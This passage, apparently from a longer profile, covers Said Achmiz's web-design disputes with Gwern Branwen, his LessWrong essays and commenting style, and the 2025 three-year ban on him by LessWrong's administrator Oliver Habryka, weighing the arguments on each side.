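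Achmiz was more clearly right about a marker meant to help readers find their place after scrolling down a screen. Branwen's prototype of December 2024 put the last word of the previous screen in bold, which worked for him because he always read to the bottom before scrolling. Achmiz and others pointed out that they didn't always do this, so for them it made random words bold. Branwen abandoned the idea because a web page can't detect where a reader has stopped.

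### Did better design bring more praise?

Branwen argues that the benefits of design may grow again after a long stretch of small returns. He recalls that for years few people mentioned his changes, and that comments became more frequent once Achmiz was adding features. In 2020, when the work was mostly bug fixes and traffic was steady, the site received more compliments than ever. Branwen suggests that once the flaws are gone, readers begin to see the design as beautiful in itself, and perhaps take it as a sign that the author is careful about other things.

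This is a site owner's recollection, without counts of comments or a comparison group. His own *Changelog* also casts doubt on the description of 2020, because it lists several visible changes that year: the dark mode switch, a new typeface for code, information boxes and popups with pictures. Some of the praise may have been a delayed response to the sidenotes and popups of 2019. Steady traffic makes it less likely that the site had more visitors, but the visitors may have been different people, or more willing to comment.

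Branwen's experiments offer little support for the idea. He has often shown different versions of a page to different visitors, and he could usually detect little difference in their behaviour, even when a design was poor. A test of indentation and justified text, finished in August 2023, again found no measurable effect. Banner ads, however, drove away enough readers that he removed them. These tests mainly measured behaviour such as time spent on a page, and a reader may admire a design without reading for longer.

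There is some evidence that the design impressed people. In December 2019, for instance, a programmer saw the sidenotes on Gwern.net and added them to a blog. Testing Branwen's larger claim would require showing randomly chosen readers the same essays in the earlier and later designs and asking for their opinions. Complaints would be worth recording too, since Branwen noticed that improvements also seemed to bring more comments from people the design infuriated.

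## Writing, commenting and the ban on LessWrong

Achmiz posted his first LessWrong comment in May 2010, a little over a year after the forum opened. The date comes from *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis, 2026), a long defence of him by Zack M. Davis, a friend and fellow LessWrong author. Over the next fifteen years Achmiz wrote mostly comments, and four of seven posts listed on his profile open with a note saying they began as comments.

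### Posts about the forum and its ideas

"Archiving link posts?", from 8 September 2018, concerned posts that consist mainly of a link to a page on another site. LessWrong stores the title and comments of such a post, but somebody else controls the text. If the other site closes, readers may find a long discussion of an essay that no longer exists. Link posts were fairly common, making up seven of fifty posts from 2018 with similar karma, and six of those seven led to personal blogs or websites.

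The post closest to his design work is *Formative vs. summative evaluations*, which applies a distinction from usability engineering, the study of how easily people can use a product. Designers begin formative evaluations as soon as they have anything to show, even a paper sketch, and repeat them for each new prototype. If a designer learns from a sketch that nobody can find the search box, only an afternoon's work is lost. Designers carry out summative evaluations when the product is nearly finished and they can make only small changes.

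Achmiz argued that the same holds for ideas. He thought readers should ask what a word means, or request a real-world example, as soon as a post appears, before a dozen other posts build on it. He saw such a question as one part of an evaluation that many commenters put together, so he thought comparing it with a full review made as little sense as comparing a piston with a car.

One commenter largely agreed but pointed out that people usually explain even good new ideas badly at first, so critics have to separate faults in the presentation from faults in the idea. The commenter also thought it more useful to ask for examples than definitions, because few people can accurately define even everyday words, while anyone whose idea has some concrete basis can usually give an example. Achmiz replied that people who ask what a word means rarely want a definition and will accept any explanation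 that gives them something to work with.

Another user objected that answering criticism takes time and emotional energy, and that a critic can overwhelm a discussion with a Gish gallop, a rapid series of weak arguments. Achmiz replied that criticism should be correct and relevant, and that it didn't matter whether it was constructive or pleasant. He said an author could answer a bad objection once and link to that answer afterwards, or downvote it and move on. But he opposed personal insults, vulgarity, spam and the publication of private information, and wanted moderators to police AI-written text heavily.

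The comparison with usability testing is weakest here. A design team decides how many people will test a prototype and when to stop, but an author on a forum controls neither, and commenters can keep asking questions without having to answer them. Early questions are still better than late ones, but the analogy doesn't show how many one person should ask.

*Do “adult developmental stages” theories have any pre-theoretic motivation?* applies a similar approach to a theory popular on LessWrong. The psychologist Robert Kegan proposed that people's ways of understanding themselves and others develop through numbered stages, some of which only adults reach. Achmiz argued that investigators should first look at how people behave, think and deal with one another, and see whether they find anything like stages to explain, before adopting a theory of them.

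The user Kaj objected to Achmiz's account of which facts would justify such a theory. Achmiz accepted that he might have chosen the wrong facts, but said that Kaj should then supply others and show that they looked like stages. He also asked readers to suppose that everyone has a score for some quality, which never falls and never exceeds 5. Most people reach 3 in early childhood, many later reach 4, and very few reach 5. The quality could be skill at rock climbing, and nobody needs a theory of adult development to explain why some people climb better than others. Another user replied that such a theory might be unnecessary without being wrong. The example shows that an ordered scale is not enough evidence for stages. Kegan's supporters would also have to show that people change in kind as they move up the scale, and the example doesn't settle whether they do.

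A third comment that became a post starts from the standard rationalist view that the facts should determine beliefs. The belief "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, however useful or comforting it may be. Achmiz contrasted this view with a claim from discussions of postrationalism, a loose movement of people who left the rationalist community or grew critical of it. When somebody asked where a related idea of Yudkowsky's came from, Achmiz recommended the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* on the correspondence theory of truth, and said that Yudkowsky's ideas often had precedents in earlier philosophy.

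### How he commented

Some of his comments drew on his web work. Achmiz tested LessWrong's sidenotes on a post with an unusually large number of footnotes and found that the other notes pushed note 32 so far down the margin that it was off the screen. Pointing at its number highlighted the note, but he couldn't see it. He had written his Gwern.net script to limit this kind of crowding.

Other comments challenged a single claim. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers had argued that computing would reach physical limits within a couple of years, and that only about a hundredfold gain in capability was still realistic. Achmiz first wrote that he struggled to imagine what could justify ruling out a thousandfold speed-up. After reading the argument, which was based on the speed of light and the difficulty of removing heat, he added that he wasn't convinced because people had repeatedly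 predicted such limits too early. Those earlier predictions are a good reason to doubt Dettmers's timing, but they don't show that his physics is wrong.

Achmiz's 2018 exchange with Benjamin Hoffman illustrates the style that later caused disputes. Hoffman's post "Zetetic Explanation" used yeast to illustrate explanations that leave readers able to work with a thing themselves. Achmiz quoted two passages in which Hoffman complained that schools teach too little that connects with students' lives, and that what they teach doesn't resemble the skills in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz's only comment was "Hm." He later explained that he thought such fiction was a poor model for teaching real skills.

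Hoffman also said that his post would enable readers to make cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions that warned of poor results from simple methods. By his own count, Achmiz wrote over a dozen further comments in the thread, totaling almost 6,000 words, and Habryka called one of them "a great comment". Achmiz was willing to explain himself at length, but another sentence in his first comment would have saved everyone from guessing what he meant.

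*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that authors always had an obligation to respond to simple requests for definitions or examples, and that readers should take a missing response as a sign of ignorance. He explained the same day that somebody else could answer instead, or the author could address the question in later work. In 2023 he added that people should feel free to ignore or downvote any comment they thought unproductive, including his.

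Davis defends the inference from silence on the grounds that authors who have no answer are more likely to stay silent. The strength of this inference depends on how often authors who do have an answer also stay silent. Suppose half of all authors could give an example, and the rest never reply. If one in ten of those who could answer stays silent, silence raises the chance that an author has no example from 50% to about 91%. If six in ten stay silent, perhaps because they are busy or dislike the exchange, the chance rises only to about 63%. Silence is some evidence against an author, but on a busy forum it may be quite weak.

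Davis also gives an example of Achmiz's persistence improving a piece of writing. Commenters had misunderstood the conclusion of a post that Davis had worked on for months, so he emailed Achmiz an explanation and then a rewrite. Achmiz still found it confusing and pointed out where an analogy Davis liked failed. After several more messages, Davis cut the analogy. He thinks the new passage is less engaging but clear. Davis had asked for this help, but authors on the forum often received it without asking.

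### The ban

On 22 August 2025, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, announced a three-year ban on Achmiz in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. He wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to get Achmiz to become a good commenter by his standards. Habryka left the account technically active because he trusted Achmiz not to post or vote with it.

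Habryka's main reason for the ban was a pattern he saw in many threads. Achmiz would ask a short question or make a brief criticism, the author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would find it insufficient. This would continue until the author gave up. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment took about five times as long as writing one. He also thought the questions implied that authors deserved a worse reputation if they didn't answer, although Achmiz denied implying this. Habryka thought the pattern drove authors away and could have ended good discussion on the site. He said Achmiz's work on GreaterWrong and other sites had made the moderators much more reluctant to ban him.

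They had tried milder measures first. They warned him in the early years of LessWrong 2.0 and later encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts, a power announced in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* in 2018. In 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and the author Duncan Sabien, they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. LessWrong's software also restricted him automatically at one point, when two unpopular comments, at −14 and −17, brought the combined score of his last twenty comments to −6.

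Habryka said that Achmiz's conduct improved for a few months after the 2023 limit, but that Achmiz then began again to call for people to censure authors who used their power to ban. Achmiz replied that he had only argued for his views and never called for censure. He also objected that the announcement presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure on his part to learn.

Habryka had compared Achmiz's questions to easily answered ones that keep interrupting a mathematics seminar. Achmiz invited readers to count how often authors had readily answered his requests for examples. A low count would undermine the comparison, but it wouldn't show whether the claims were empty or were sound but had examples that took work to find. Instead of a ban, Achmiz suggested letting users ignore one another and creating separate sections with different standards of rigour.

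The two also disagreed about how many authors Achmiz had discouraged. Habryka said that many top authors cited him as a top reason for not posting or commenting. Sabien withheld an essay because of Achmiz, and several other authors complained about his comments. But Davis found that two people Habryka had named were doubtful examples. Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, remembered no personal experience with Achmiz, though he later said he trusted Habryka's memory of their conversation. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had become positive. Some of the complaints are well documented, but Habryka's claim about "many" top authors is not. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without the complaints.

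Achmiz's defenders argued that his requests for examples and definitions exposed weak arguments that other readers let pass. One user wrote that Achmiz's comment was often the only clear criticism of a vague post. Davis added that authors who disliked the questions could ban Achmiz from their own posts, as eight users had, and that readers could downvote poor questions. Habryka thought votes were unreliable here. He doesn't look at voting data, but he guessed that after a few replies only moderators and a small group of very active users were still voting.

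Vaniver, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied to Davis that unpleasant comments have a real downside and that basic courtesy helps an intellectual forum function. Their disagreement is partly about facts, but neither side counted how many posts Achmiz's questions had improved and how many they had prevented.

The ban was still in force when Davis published his defence on 30 May 2026, and he didn't expect the moderators to reverse it. Under its original terms, the ban ends in August 2028.
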